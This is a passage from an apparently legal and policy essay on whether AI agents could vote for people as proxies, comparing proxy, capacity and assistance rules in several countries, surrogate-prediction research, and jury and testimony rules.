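A Dutch proxy's role is to carry out an instruction. However well the neighbour knows the woman, she still has to tell him whom to vote for. Although the legislature was worried about dishonest proxies rather than AI, the rule clearly excludes voting on a predicted preference. A general permission to "vote as you think I would" fails for the same reason. A standing instruction might be allowed if it always identified one person, such as whoever heads party X's list.

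The rule is also nearly impossible to enforce, as the ministry admits. Polling staff do not ask about instructions, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from seeing whether the proxy followed them. Ignoring an instruction is not in itself a crime. The law instead punishes soliciting, which means deliberately approaching someone to get them to hand over their proxy vote, and the penalty is up to six months in prison.

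British guidance is similar to the Dutch law. Surrey LGR Hub's *Proxy vote* advises people to appoint someone they trust and tells them they will need to name the candidate or referendum outcome they want. In France, voters use the online form to name the proxy and the election or period the appointment covers, but not a candidate. At the polling station, the proxy shows an identity document, takes the ballot papers into the booth and signs the register beside the absent voter's name, and nobody asks what the voter wanted.

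A French or British voter can therefore tell a trusted friend "you decide" and expect the vote to count. This is the closest existing practice to an AI proxy with a general permission, and supporters of AI proxies could reasonably cite it. However, it seems to exist more because voting is secret than because legislators decided that a friend's guess is good enough.

The duty to instruct also serves to keep voting power equal. Critics of the Dutch system complain that a proxy gains up to two extra votes, contrary to "one man, one vote". According to the NVVB, an association of Dutch municipal registry staff, the traditional defence is that proxies who follow instructions still decide only their own vote. That defence fails if the proxy chooses how to cast the other votes. An AI proxy has no vote of its own, so no person gains an extra one, but a party lean like the one in the Japanese study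 would still affect many users' ballots.

### Why the proxy must be a voter

All three countries exclude AI agents, because a proxy must have the right to vote in the same election. In the Netherlands, the proxy must cast the absent voter's ballot at the same time as their own. A British proxy can apply to vote by post instead of going to a polling station, but must still be on the electoral register. The original text of the *Representation of the People Act 1983* already limited proxies to Commonwealth and Irish citizens who were under no legal incapacity to vote, apart from their age.

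A legislature could drop this requirement, but the limits on how many votes one person may carry would be harder to adapt. A Dutch proxy may vote for two other people, and a bill before parliament would reduce this to one. A British proxy may vote for four, at most two of them ordinary voters living in the country. A French proxy may normally vote for two, with at most one of the appointments made inside France, or for three if any of the voters are registered at consulates.

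Dutch voters cast 991,649 proxy votes in October 2025. Because each person may carry at most two, at least 495,825 people must have carried them. If AI agents had cast those votes, models from a handful of companies might have chosen or transmitted all of them. Each agent would respect the limit by serving a single user, but the limit would no longer prevent a few actors from influencing many ballots. To preserve that purpose, lawmakers would have to cap the number of voters who rely on one model or company, which would be a very different kind of rule.

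Voters who appoint a human proxy also have some time to change their minds. French voters can cancel the appointment at any time, and can vote in person if the proxy has not yet voted. British voters can also vote in person before the proxy does, unless the proxy has arranged to vote by post, according to Tunbridge Wells Borough Council's *Voting by proxy*. Dutch voters who used the back of the voting pass to appoint a proxy can ask for the pass back, according to a notice in the municipal gazette, Gemeenteblad (2025). This works only if the proxy returns it. The Municipality of The Hague's *Dutch voters abroad* warned that Dutch voters abroad could not undo the appointment in the 2024 European election.

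An agent with access to an online voting system could vote in the first minute of polling. A right to withdraw would then be of little use unless the system held the vote back until the polls closed or let the voter replace it.

A voter might also have an agent choose the candidate and a neighbour cast the vote. Under the Dutch rule, the agent could pass on a choice the voter had made, and arguably one it had predicted and the voter had confirmed. If the agent sent a prediction unasked, the voter would have given no instruction. The neighbour, who sees only a message with a candidate's name, couldn't tell whether the voter had given an instruction.

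### Powers of attorney and help with voting in the United States

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another, called the agent, to act for them, usually in money matters. In the United States it generally does not carry the right to vote. Florida's power of attorney statute, for example, forbids the agent to vote in a public election on the other person's behalf, and no wording in the document can change that. The same list of prohibitions covers making or revoking the person's will. Someone with authority to sell a woman's house therefore still can't fill in her ballot. It would be odd if the general permission she gives a consumer AI product, probably with far less formality, could do more. (Germany goes further and bans voting through any representative.)

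Section 208 of the federal Voting Rights Act guarantees that voters who need assistance because of blindness, disability or an inability to read or write can choose anyone to help them except their employer, their union or someone acting for either. The helper may read out or mark the ballot, but the voter decides how to vote. Software that reads a ballot aloud or marks it on command does the same job. The Dutch right to help in the booth is narrower. It covers voters with physical disabilities but not those with intellectual disabilities or low literacy, as ODIHR (2025), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, points out.

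Section 208 excludes employers and unions because they have power over the voter. The same concern would apply to an AI agent that an employer provides and manages, even if the agent only carried out instructions.

### Family pressure and bought votes

International bodies accept proxy voting reluctantly, if at all. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, called for very strict rules on proxies and a limit on how many one voter may hold in its 2002 Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters. The code treats secrecy as both a right and a duty of the voter, and calls for a ban on family voting and any other control by one voter over another's vote.

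ODIHR has advised the Netherlands to reconsider proxy voting because it is inconsistent with a secret ballot. Many of the people ODIHR's team met there in July 2025 saw it as a convenient and long-established practice, and ODIHR (2026) still listed alternatives to proxy voting among its unaddressed recommendations. In a notice in the official gazette, the government concedes that proxy voting cannot fully guarantee the secrecy and freedom of the vote (Staatscourant, 2024).

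Much of the worry concerns families. After the 2024 European election, more than 81% of people who had cast a proxy vote said it was for a partner, parent or child. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties gives the example of a father who often announces at dinner that the family votes only for party X. When his son receives his first voting pass, the father tells him to hand it over because the son would otherwise get it wrong. This may be criminal soliciting. A student who offers to take a housemate's pass because the housemate will be at work all day is only helping. In both cases someone arrives at the polling station with a signed pass, so they look identical there.

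An AI proxy would not necessarily protect the son. His father could no longer take the pass, but he could tell the son what to put in the agent's settings and check afterwards that he had done it. The agent itself might also keep offering to take over its user's vote, which Dutch law tries to stop people from doing. The government advises the public that nobody may offer to vote for someone else, which is stricter than the ministry's view of the helpful student. Heerma has also told the Tweede Kamer that parties and candidates who approach voters for their proxies are soliciting. The same objection would apply to a party that promoted its own voting agent.

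Known abuse is rare. Heerma counted thirteen criminal complaints about soliciting between 1998 and 2015, and one prosecution after the 2022 municipal elections. The ministry acknowledges that people are less likely to report their own relatives, so these figures probably understate the problem.

The most serious recent case came in March 2026 in Gorinchem, a Dutch town with 31,000 eligible voters. Some polling stations reported unusually high numbers of proxies, and the mayor filed a complaint alleging that people had solicited votes and forged signatures. The council voted 13 to 12 to rerun the election, the first time a Dutch council had done so over alleged fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Gorinchem holds new election after claims of proxy vote fraud* (2026). In June police arrested six people on suspicion of forgery and soliciting votes, according to Hart van Nederland's *Zes mensen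 aangehouden in onderzoek naar stemfraude Gorinchem* (2026). By early July Heerma had ordered a study of the whole proxy system, according to Nieuws.nl's *Ministerie onderzoekt volmachtstemmen na Gorinchem* (2026).

Proxies suit vote buyers because the buyer can cast the vote personally and doesn't have to trust the seller. The election observer group Democracy Volunteers warns of this in its *Final report Netherlands parliamentary elections 2023*, and also warns that a proxy may ignore the voter's wishes. After eight observations in the Netherlands, the group called for an end to proxies that voters can sign over on election day (*Dutch should end on demand proxy voting*).

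The best argument for keeping proxies is that many people would otherwise miss the vote. In a survey after the 2024 European election, 54% of voters who had given a proxy said they would not have voted without one. If that share held for all 716,963 proxy votes, proxies added about 387,000 votes. People can be wrong about what they would have done, but even a fraction of that number far exceeds the known cases of abuse. Early voting, which the bill to lower the Dutch limit would also introduce, would help people who are away on election day but not those who can't leave home.

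Supporters of AI proxies could make the same argument, and might add that not everyone has a relative or neighbour to ask. But the argument supports only part of what they propose. A sick woman who knows whom she wants to vote for needs someone to deliver her choice, and an agent could do that on her instruction without predicting anything. Prediction helps people who could vote but haven't decided, and the case for letting an agent decide for them has to rest on something other than access to the ballot.

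### The secret ballot and the agent's records

A secret ballot stops other people from finding out how someone voted. It also stops voters from proving how they voted, even if they want to. This lack of proof makes vote buying risky for the buyer. An employer who threatens to sack anyone who votes for the wrong party has the same problem, since staff can vote as they like and lie about it.

A human proxy knows how the absent voter's ballot was marked, so the vote is no longer fully secret, but the proxy usually can't prove to anyone else how it was marked. A vote buyer who wants certainty therefore has to become the proxy, and the limit of two votes makes it slow to buy enough to steal an election. Events in Gorinchem suggest that some people may still try.

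An AI agent that voted would normally leave proof of how it voted. Meta's Muse records everything it does, which is a sensible safeguard for most tasks. With a vote, the user would have a record of the choice, and the AI company may have one too. The user could show the record to a vote buyer, who would no longer need to collect voting passes or worry about the limit on proxies. The buyer could pay once for a standing instruction and ask to see the record after each election. If the agent ran on a work account, the employer might be able to read the record without asking. The AI company might also have to give the record to a court, or hackers might steal it.

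If the record is deleted, the user can't find out whether the agent voted as they wished. But a record that would let the user catch an error would also show a vote buyer how the agent voted. Encryption might keep the record from the company and from hackers, but the user could still choose to show it to a buyer.

Prediction makes secrecy even harder, because an agent that deleted its record of the vote would usually still have its file of the user's opinions. Anyone with that file and the same model could give the model the same ballot and would probably get the same answer. The file is stronger evidence of how an AI proxy voted than of how someone voted in person, because it largely determined the proxy's vote.

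Many countries already accept similar risks with postal voting, where a relative can stand over the voter and the voter can photograph the completed ballot. Heerma defends proxies by pointing out that nobody can be sure a postal voter chose freely either. An AI agent would differ in degree, by making proof of how someone voted much easier to produce and to check in bulk.

An election authority could also make the proof less useful to vote buyers. Estonia, which has internet voting, lets people vote again and counts only the last vote. With this system, a voter could show a buyer the agent's record and then secretly replace the vote. That would protect people who are willing and able to cast the second vote themselves, but it would do much less for those who relied on an agent because they couldn't or didn't want to vote.

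## Voting for people who cannot decide for themselves

A woman with advanced dementia may be unable to choose a candidate, instruct a proxy or approve an agent's suggestion. Anyone who voted on her behalf would have to work out what she would want, which is very close to what an AI proxy does. The case for allowing this is stronger for her than for a busy voter, because she may otherwise have no vote. Relatives and courts already decide where such people live and whether surgeons operate on them, but Germany and England and Wales forbid anyone to vote on their behalf.

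In both legal systems, voting is a strictly personal act. Such an act has legal effect only if the person performs it or decides on it themselves, so a representative cannot do it for them. Marriage is the most familiar example.

### England and Wales

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows other people to make decisions for an adult who is unable to make them. Depending on the matter, the decision-maker may be a carer, an attorney the person appointed in advance, a court-appointed deputy, or the court itself. Whoever decides must act in the person's best interests and consider the person's past and present wishes, especially anything written down while the person could still decide, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the choice. If a man always said he would never leave his home town, an attorney choosing a care home must take that into account but may still choose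 one elsewhere if that is in his best interests.

As originally enacted, section 27 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* excludes from this scheme consent to marriage, sexual relations, a child's adoption and a divorce based on two years' separation, among other family matters. Section 29 excludes voting in a referendum or an election for public office, with no exception for people whose views are well known. An attorney therefore can't cast a man's vote for the party he supported for fifty years.

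Many of the excluded decisions seem to lose their point if somebody else makes them. A marriage, for example, is hardly a marriage if only the bride's attorney has agreed to it. Importance alone doesn't explain the exclusions, since others may consent to a life-saving operation. The loss of point explains the exclusion of voting quite well, but that of adoption less well. The exclusions also vary by jurisdiction. An English court can make a will for someone who lacks capacity, whereas Florida forbids an agent with a power of attorney to do so.

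Section 29 leaves the person's own right to vote intact. *Mental incapacity is not a legal incapacity to vote* (The Small Places, 2017) explains that legislation in 2006 removed mental capacity as a condition for voting, and that a care worker who stops a resident from voting for lack of capacity acts unlawfully. This still happens, and in a survey by the charity Mencap, 17% of people with learning disabilities said others had prevented them from voting because of the mistaken belief that it requires capacity. In 2017, people registering to vote also had to declare that their details were true. Anyone unable to do that needed an attorney or deputy to register them, though an attorney still could not vote on their behalf.

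### Section 14 of the German Federal Elections Act

German law is more detailed about what a helper may do. Section 14(4) of the *Federal Elections Act* (2024), in the Federal Returning Officer's official English translation, requires people to vote only once and personally, and bars anyone from voting on their behalf. Section 14(5) lets voters get help if they cannot read or if a disability prevents them from casting their vote. The helper may only give practical assistance in communicating a decision the voter has already "taken and expressed". Help is unlawful if it involves abusive influence, if it replaces or alters the voter's own opinion or decision, or if the helper has a conflict of interest.

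The legislature wrote these clauses for human helpers, but most of them give a fairly clear answer for an AI agent.

| Clause | Agent marks a choice the voter has stated | Agent votes on a predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Voters must vote personally, without a representative | Probably complies, if the agent works as the voter's tool | Breaks the rule |
| Only voters who cannot read or have a relevant disability may get help | Complies for them, but not for a voter who is merely busy | Being busy is no excuse here either |
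| The helper is "another person" | Unclear, since software is not a person | Unclear |
| Help is limited to communicating a stated decision | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| Help must not replace or alter the voter's decision | Complies | Breaks the rule |
| No abusive influence or conflict of interest | Depends on the agent and its supplier | Depends on them even more |

A supplier might well have a conflict of interest in an election about AI regulation or taxes on technology companies. It would also have to comply with section 33, which requires helpers to keep the vote secret, although many agents keep records.

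A disabled voter who approves an agent's suggestion has arguably made and expressed a decision, but the suggestion may have changed the opinion behind it. A standing instruction to vote for party X can be ambiguous in Germany, where each voter has one vote for a party list and another for a local candidate. The instruction clearly covers the first vote, but it covers the second only if the voter also meant whichever candidate the party nominates.

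The Federal Returning Officer's *Voting right may be exercised only once* (2014) reminded voters that voting without being entitled to is a crime under section 107a of the German Criminal Code. In 2019 the federal parliament extended the offence to helpers who vote against the voter's stated decision, or when the voter has stated none. Correctly guessing what the voter wanted is therefore no defence. If an AI agent cast such a vote, prosecutors would have to find a person responsible, and it is unclear who that would be.

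### The Bavarian case

The most direct legal test of voting by representatives came in Bavaria. Until 2019 the state excluded two groups from voting in state and local elections: people with a court-appointed guardian for all their affairs, and offenders in psychiatric hospitals who were not criminally responsible. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down similar federal exclusions in January 2019, and Bavaria repealed its own that summer.

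One applicant argued that this did not go far enough. Bavaria lets anyone ask its constitutional court to annul a state law that violates fundamental rights, and the court's decision of 7 December 2021, VerfGH München's *Unzulässige Popularklage für ein inklusives Wahlrecht* (2021), records the argument. People who could not make a political decision were now on the electoral roll and received ballot papers, but the law required them to vote in person, which they could not do. The applicant said that some would mark the paper at random and others would be used by relatives or carers who wanted a second vote. The applicant therefore asked for a narrow exception allowing a legal representative to decide for them, subject to review by a judge, and argued that this would depart no further from ballot secrecy than the existing exception for blind voters.

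The Bavarian parliament replied that the right to vote is personal and cannot be transferred or waived, because it entitles a person to take part in government as someone who decides for themselves. A voter may stay at home but cannot pass the responsibility to somebody else. The parliament also described elections as a dialogue between voters and candidates, in which the voter must at least have had an equal chance to take part.

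The court dismissed the whole application as inadmissible. It found that the old exclusions no longer had legal effect, so there was no reason to review them. It also said the new rules gave disabled adults the same right to vote as everyone else, and that their disadvantage arose in practice rather than from the law. On the exception, the applicant was in effect asking the court to make the legislature act, but had not shown that the constitution required the legislature to do so. The decision is therefore not a ruling on the merits after a full hearing.

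Even so, VerfGH München explained why the proposal would have failed. Following its earlier case law, it said that the constitution does not permit a representative or trustee to vote for someone. The representative would in practice hold an extra vote, because the person could rarely give binding instructions. Nor could a judge prevent abuse. Objective criteria can show which medical treatment serves a patient, but not which party serves a voter. The court considered the effects of proxy voting on an election less predictable than if the person did not vote, or voted more or less at random.

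Votes cast at random largely cancel out, but guardians who as a group favoured one party would shift the result, as would AI proxies that shared a political leaning.

The lack of an objective test is a weaker objection to a representative who predicts the person's vote than to one who votes in the person's interests. If a woman belonged to the same party for fifty years before she developed dementia, a judge could examine the evidence of what she would have chosen. But the court's main reason concerns who makes the decision, and better evidence of her preferences doesn't address that. The court added that nobody may help a person to vote if a mental condition prevents them from making the decision. That seems to rule out even a written instruction, given in the early stages of dementia, to keep voting for a particular party. By the time somebody needed to use the instruction, she could no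 longer reconsider or withdraw it.

### Nussbaum's argument for voting by guardians

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum reached the opposite conclusion in a 2009 article. Wasserman and McMahan quote her at length before criticising her in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People with cognitive disabilities, however severe, are fellow citizens with equal human dignity.
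2. Equal respect for their dignity requires that they have an equal right to vote and to serve on juries.
3. If they cannot use these rights, they "do not count" politically, and nobody weighs their interests.
4. Some of them cannot form a view about whom to vote for, or communicate one to a guardian.
5. Guardians already represent them in matters such as property and contracts.
6. Their guardians should therefore vote on their behalf and in their interests.

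The conclusion applies to fewer people than it may seem to. In *Supported Voting*, Khorasanee and Carter describe three groups that Nussbaum distinguishes. Some people could vote if polling stations made better provision for them. Others know what they want but need an interpreter, because only a few people close to them can understand them. Only the third group, people who cannot form or communicate a coherent view, need someone else to choose for them.

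Wasserman and McMahan dispute the second premise by pointing to children. A twelve-year-old usually understands far more about politics than an adult with the most severe cognitive impairments, yet few people think that denying her a vote insults her dignity. If they are right, full moral status does not entail a right to vote. Nussbaum could reply that the child will vote later. Wasserman and McMahan answer that nobody would think a promise of a vote at 50 satisfied a 30-year-old's rights.

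Wasserman and McMahan's more basic objection is that voting for someone is unlike managing her property. If a guardian sells a woman's house, the sale is real and the money is hers. But a vote is a decision based on a judgement, and when a guardian votes, the judgement is the guardian's. The vote may serve the woman's interests, but she has not exercised her right. Nussbaum had argued that any ground for excluding people like her would also exclude docile or ignorant voters. Wasserman and McMahan reply that an ignorant voter still votes, though badly, whereas a person who cannot form any judgement does not vote at all. They add that everyone else is free to vote against their own interests, which a conscientious guardian could never do for her.

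On the third premise, Wasserman and McMahan discuss an alternative from Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who would also have trustees represent people unable to assess their own interests. Unlike Nussbaum, Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that this denies those people the right to vote, and they argue that it protects them better. Their account describes more accurately what a guardian does, but it gives up the equal status that Nussbaum wanted to secure.

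Khorasanee and Carter share her aim but think guardianship is too paternalistic. A person's interests rarely show which party to vote for. One guardian might vote for more disability funding, another might vote for tax cuts meant to help the whole economy, and a third might like the spending plans but distrust the party proposing them. Without oversight, a guardian could also vote twice in their own interests. Khorasanee and Carter instead propose that a trained aide work with the person to develop a political preference, then cast the vote for them. The aide should not be the person's carer, and someone else should regularly check the aide's work.

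The more a person can contribute to a political choice, the more the preference is their own. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may have firm values and need only repeated reminders of what the candidates propose. For the most severely impaired people, an aide may have to construct a political choice from a love of music or compassion for animals, which is hard to distinguish from an AI proxy's prediction. Wasserman and McMahan compare such help to making a suit that fits the customer well but is still the tailor's work. Khorasanee and Carter reply that a good tailor consults the customer about the cloth and the buttons. Their reply is much less convincing when the customer cannot answer.

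Both sides of this debate must take account of Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which obliges states to ensure that disabled people can take part in political life on an equal basis with others, including by voting. States must protect the free expression of their will as voters and, where necessary and at their request, let a person of their choice assist them. The article also refers to participation through "freely chosen representatives", which most naturally means elected politicians. *Intellectual Disability and the Human Right to Vote* (Anderson 2012) explains that the convention has made it harder to defend blanket bans on voting by everyone under guardianship. Nussbaum's supporters can therefore cite the convention's demand for equality, but its emphasis on the voter's own will and request counts against them. Khorasanee and Carter read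 the convention as requiring states to replace decisions by guardians with supported decisions.

### Votes for children

In Germany, supporters of a "right to vote from birth" want children to hold the vote and their parents to cast it for them until they reach a certain age. Two cross-party groups in the Bundestag have introduced proposals for this. Adrian (2018), in *Ist ein Wahlrecht ab Geburt rechtlich möglich?*, defends the idea and counts about 11.5 million German citizens under 18 who have no vote in federal elections. Most lawyers think it would need a constitutional amendment, because the constitution sets the voting age at 18, and Adrian acknowledges that most constitutional scholars reject it altogether.

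Some Catholic dioceses use the model in parish council elections. Vienna has done so since 1970, with a separate ballot paper for the child. In Aachen, parishes that choose the system give each parent half of the child's vote, so parents who disagree can vote differently. By 2006 about half the parishes in the diocese of Osnabrück had adopted a version of the model. These elections show that the model is practicable, but they are weak evidence about the risks of using it nationally, because a parish council has much less power than a national parliament.

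Adrian argues that adults already have to consider children's interests when they vote, and that parents are better placed to do so than the whole electorate. He also thinks the vote remains direct when parents cast it for their children, because no intermediary chooses the members of parliament afterward. Strohmeier, in *Family Voting Right reloaded*, concludes that not even a constitutional amendment could introduce voting by parents for their children. The Bavarian court noted that the constitution does not require parental votes, and asked why disabled adults should get representatives when children and people too ill to vote do not.

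Parents voting on behalf of a baby would choose what they thought was good for the child, because a baby has no political preferences to predict. They could predict a teenager's preferences, but they could also ask the teenager. Some supporters of parental voting would therefore let children claim the vote for themselves, for example from the age of 14. Under that version, parents would stop voting for children once they could decide for themselves, whereas an AI proxy would vote for adults who already can.

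### How well human surrogates predict

Medicine offers the best evidence on how well people predict each other's wishes. When a patient can no longer decide, doctors in many countries turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate should apply a standard called substituted judgment. As *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes it, the surrogate first asks what the patient would have decided if able to, and then treats that answer as the right decision.

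Surrogates often wrongly predict what patients would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked people what treatment they would want in situations such as a coma, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would have assigned, and talking about treatment beforehand did not help. Evidence on the value of such talks is mixed, though, since a 1994 study in the review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. Median accuracy in the dementia review was 71%.

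Even these figures can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, which asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about hypothetical strokes, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but agreement was poor after allowing for chance. In one scenario, surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug in 96% of cases. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for every patient, without knowing anything about them, would have been slightly more accurate.

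Shalowitz and colleagues tested a similarly crude rule, which assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule predicted patients' wishes correctly in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates did so in 78.4% of the same cases. Such a rule is useful to a doctor with no other information. In an election, however, an equally accurate rule might give every incapacitated person's vote to the party most popular among similar people, which would enlarge the majority and leave everyone who disagreed with it unrepresented.

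Relatives also tend to overestimate what they know. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 older people in Switzerland with those of their partners. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. On average, they gave the exact answer on a four-point scale for only 5.1 of 11 preferences, although they got the general direction right for 8.6. However, people who felt more confident were more accurate.

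One problem is that surrogates bring in their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. A guardian who did the same when voting for someone else would unintentionally cast a second vote of their own. This is the abuse that worried the Bavarian court, and checking the guardian's honesty would not catch it.

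Some bioethicists propose using AI to predict which treatment a patient who cannot decide would choose. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a language model on material by or about the patient. Another team's early prototype, which used somewhat different methods, was up to 70.6% accurate, at least as accurate as human surrogates are typically estimated to be. The questions differ too much for a fair comparison with AI agents that predict political choices, although the accuracy figures are not far apart. Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully verify a prediction about a patient who can no longer answer. They also welcome a suggestion that the model could draft an advance directive, a written statement of treatment wishes, for people to correct and approve while they still can.

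Accuracy of around 70% is acceptable in medicine largely because somebody has to decide. If a patient in a coma develops pneumonia, doctors must either give her antibiotics or withhold them, and waiting amounts to withholding them. An election, however, can go ahead without her vote. Nussbaum would object that leaving her out also harms her, since politicians have less reason to care about people who never vote. But a guess that is wrong about three times in ten is a poor way to make politicians care about what she wants, and trustees or disability organisations can argue for her interests without voting in her name.

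## Jury service, oaths and the law of non-delegable duties

In law, a person with a "non-delegable" duty can usually still give the work to someone else, but stays legally responsible if that person does it carelessly. The doctrine therefore helps to settle who should answer for an AI agent's mistakes, but not whether people may use an agent at all for tasks such as voting.

### The Woodland case

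The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), also known as *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association*. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulty during a school swimming lesson at a pool in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been careless. Neither worked for Essex County Council, which was responsible for the school. The council had hired a small business to run the lessons, and that business had supplied them both.

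Normally this would have protected the council, because employers are liable for the carelessness of their employees but generally not for that of independent contractors they hire. The girl argued that the council owed her a duty of its own to make sure the lesson was run carefully, whoever ran it. Two lower courts rejected this argument before any trial. The Supreme Court unanimously revived it and sent the case back to the High Court to establish the facts.

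Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, put aside an older group of cases about dangerous work and hazards on the highway. He found five common features in the remaining cases.

1. The claimant is a child, a patient or someone else who depends heavily on the defendant for protection.
2. The claimant was already in the defendant's care before anything went wrong, and the relationship implies a positive duty to protect them.
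3. The claimant has no say in whether the defendant does the work itself or uses someone else.
4. The defendant has given a third party part of that duty, along with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
5. The third party was careless in that task itself, and not in something incidental to it.

On the facts she alleged, the girl's case had all five features. Lady Hale, who agreed, imagined three girls injured in similar lessons. One girl's parents pay for a private school, another's school employs its own swimming teachers, and the third's hires them from outside. The first two can sue their schools, and she thought ordinary people would be baffled if the third could not.

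The duty does not make a council liable for a taxi firm's carelessness if the council only has to arrange and pay for a child's taxi to school, provided it chose the firm with care. The judgment also does not stop councils from hiring swimming teachers. Lord Sumption wrote that the work involved "may well be delegable, and usually is".

### Responsibility for what an agent files

Hardly any civic act would meet the conditions in *Woodland*. A bus driver who comments on a proposed rest-break rule does not have the government agency in his care, and the agency isn't vulnerable in the way a child is. An AI agent also cannot be a negligent contractor, because it is not a legal person, so the case applies to AI agents only by analogy.

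The analogy is still useful. Lady Hale wrote that a school does not discharge its responsibility "simply by choosing apparently competent people". By the same reasoning, a user whose agent filed a false statement in their name would still be responsible even if they had picked a well-reviewed product. US tax law is already this strict with people who rely on human helpers. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor relied on a lawyer to file an estate tax return, and the lawyer's office left the deadline off its calendar. The return was three months late, and the US Supreme Court upheld the penalty.

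Courts in England and Wales take a similar approach to AI. Judges may use it, but Lord Justice Birss, their lead judge for AI, stresses that they are personally responsible for "all material produced in their name" (UK Human Rights Blog, *The latest judicial guidance on AI*, 2025). People without a lawyer may use it too. A judge who suspects that they prepared a document with a chatbot should ask what checks they made and tell them that they are responsible for what they submit (New Law Journal, *Chatbot & AI guidance refresh for judges*, 2025).

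Responsibility is most useful when someone can find a mistake and correct it. A court can award damages to an injured child, but no payment would correct a vote that an AI proxy cast wrongly in a secret ballot. The user is also one of the people wronged, so holding the user responsible gives them no remedy. Responsibility also doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) mentions two US federal judges who issued decisions with serious factual errors linked to apparent AI use in their chambers.

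Anyone who thinks people must perform a civic act themselves therefore needs a different argument, based on the act's purpose. That is the legal argument against delegating strictly personal acts such as marriage. Courts and governments also do not let people delegate jury service, sworn testimony or the citizenship oath, though for different reasons.

### Jury service

A court may excuse someone from jury service, but it will not let them send a friend instead. The court needs a group of people whom both sides have had a chance to question, who have heard the same evidence and who have discussed it with each other, and the friend would meet none of these conditions. Individual jurors can be replaced if the group still meets them. In US federal trials, alternate jurors can hear all the evidence and take over if a juror falls ill. If that happens after the jury has begun its discussions, the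 judge must tell the jurors to start them again.

A predicted preference would be worse than useless in jury service, because lawyers question potential jurors before a trial partly to find those who have already made up their minds. If an agent could tell from a woman's past opinions that she would convict, that would be a good reason to keep her off the jury. If the agent instead listened to the evidence and reached a verdict, the verdict would be the agent's, not hers.

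Courts don't let jurors take even outside advice. A juror may not ask a chatbot what "negligence" means, although a voter may ask one which candidate to choose. Jurors must rely only on the evidence admitted at trial and the judge's instructions. A chatbot may describe the law of the wrong state or cite a case that doesn't exist, and no lawyer can cross-examine it. National Law Review describes asking a chatbot as more dangerous than an ordinary web search, because jurors probably recognise a Wikipedia article as informal but may mistake a chatbot's confident, legal-sounding answer for the law.

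On 16 June 2026, during jury selection for a murder trial in Georgia, the judge learned that a potential juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and told others in the group what it said. The judge held the person in contempt, dismissed the whole group and postponed the trial until November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026). The defendant had already waited years for trial because of the pandemic.

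The rule is much older than chatbots. *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct* (Curcio, 2026) reports that on the same day in Los Angeles, a judge declared a mistrial in a civil case against the singer Chris Brown because a juror had researched the case online and shared the results with other jurors. In both cases, the misconduct was consulting an outside source and sharing the information.

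Many other cases probably go unnoticed. As of late June 2026, no court was known to have overturned a civil verdict because a juror used AI, according to a National Law Review article. To overturn one, a judge would have to work out what the juror asked, what the chatbot answered and whether the answer affected the verdict. The article advises lawyers to request jury instructions that mention generative AI by name, because a ban on "internet research" may not be explicit enough.

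Replacing the whole jury with AI is different from having an AI proxy stand in for a particular person who owes jury service. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial the school held in October 2025 with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jurors. They discussed the case and unanimously acquitted a Black teenager of robbery. The judge in the real case on which the trial was based had found the defendant guilty. One case cannot show who was right. A supporter of AI juries would also have to explain why members of the community should no longer decide such cases.

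### Sworn testimony

US federal rules require ordinary witnesses to testify from personal knowledge, such as what they saw, heard or did, and require all witnesses to swear or affirm that they will tell the truth. The other side can cross-examine them to test their memory and honesty, and a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury. An AI agent can't go to prison, and its prediction of what its user would say is not evidence of what happened.

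If an agent ordered a taxi for its user at 9.14pm, its log may be better evidence of the time than the user's memory. Lawyers would present the log as a document and would have to show that it was authentic.

Courts have also rejected human stand-ins. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the prosecution relied on a laboratory report about a driver's blood alcohol. The analyst who had signed it was on unpaid leave, so a colleague who knew the laboratory's procedures testified instead. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the driver was entitled to question the original analyst. The colleague could explain how the laboratory normally did such tests, but not what the analyst had done with this blood sample.

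Witnesses must also give their own answers. An English insolvency judge rejected a man's testimony after discovering that someone was coaching him through smartglasses, according to 404 Media's *Witness Caught Using Smartglasses in Court Blames it all on ChatGPT*. When his phone lost its connection to the glasses, the coach's voice came out of the phone, and the witness blamed ChatGPT. Even if ChatGPT had supplied the answers, they would not have been his own.

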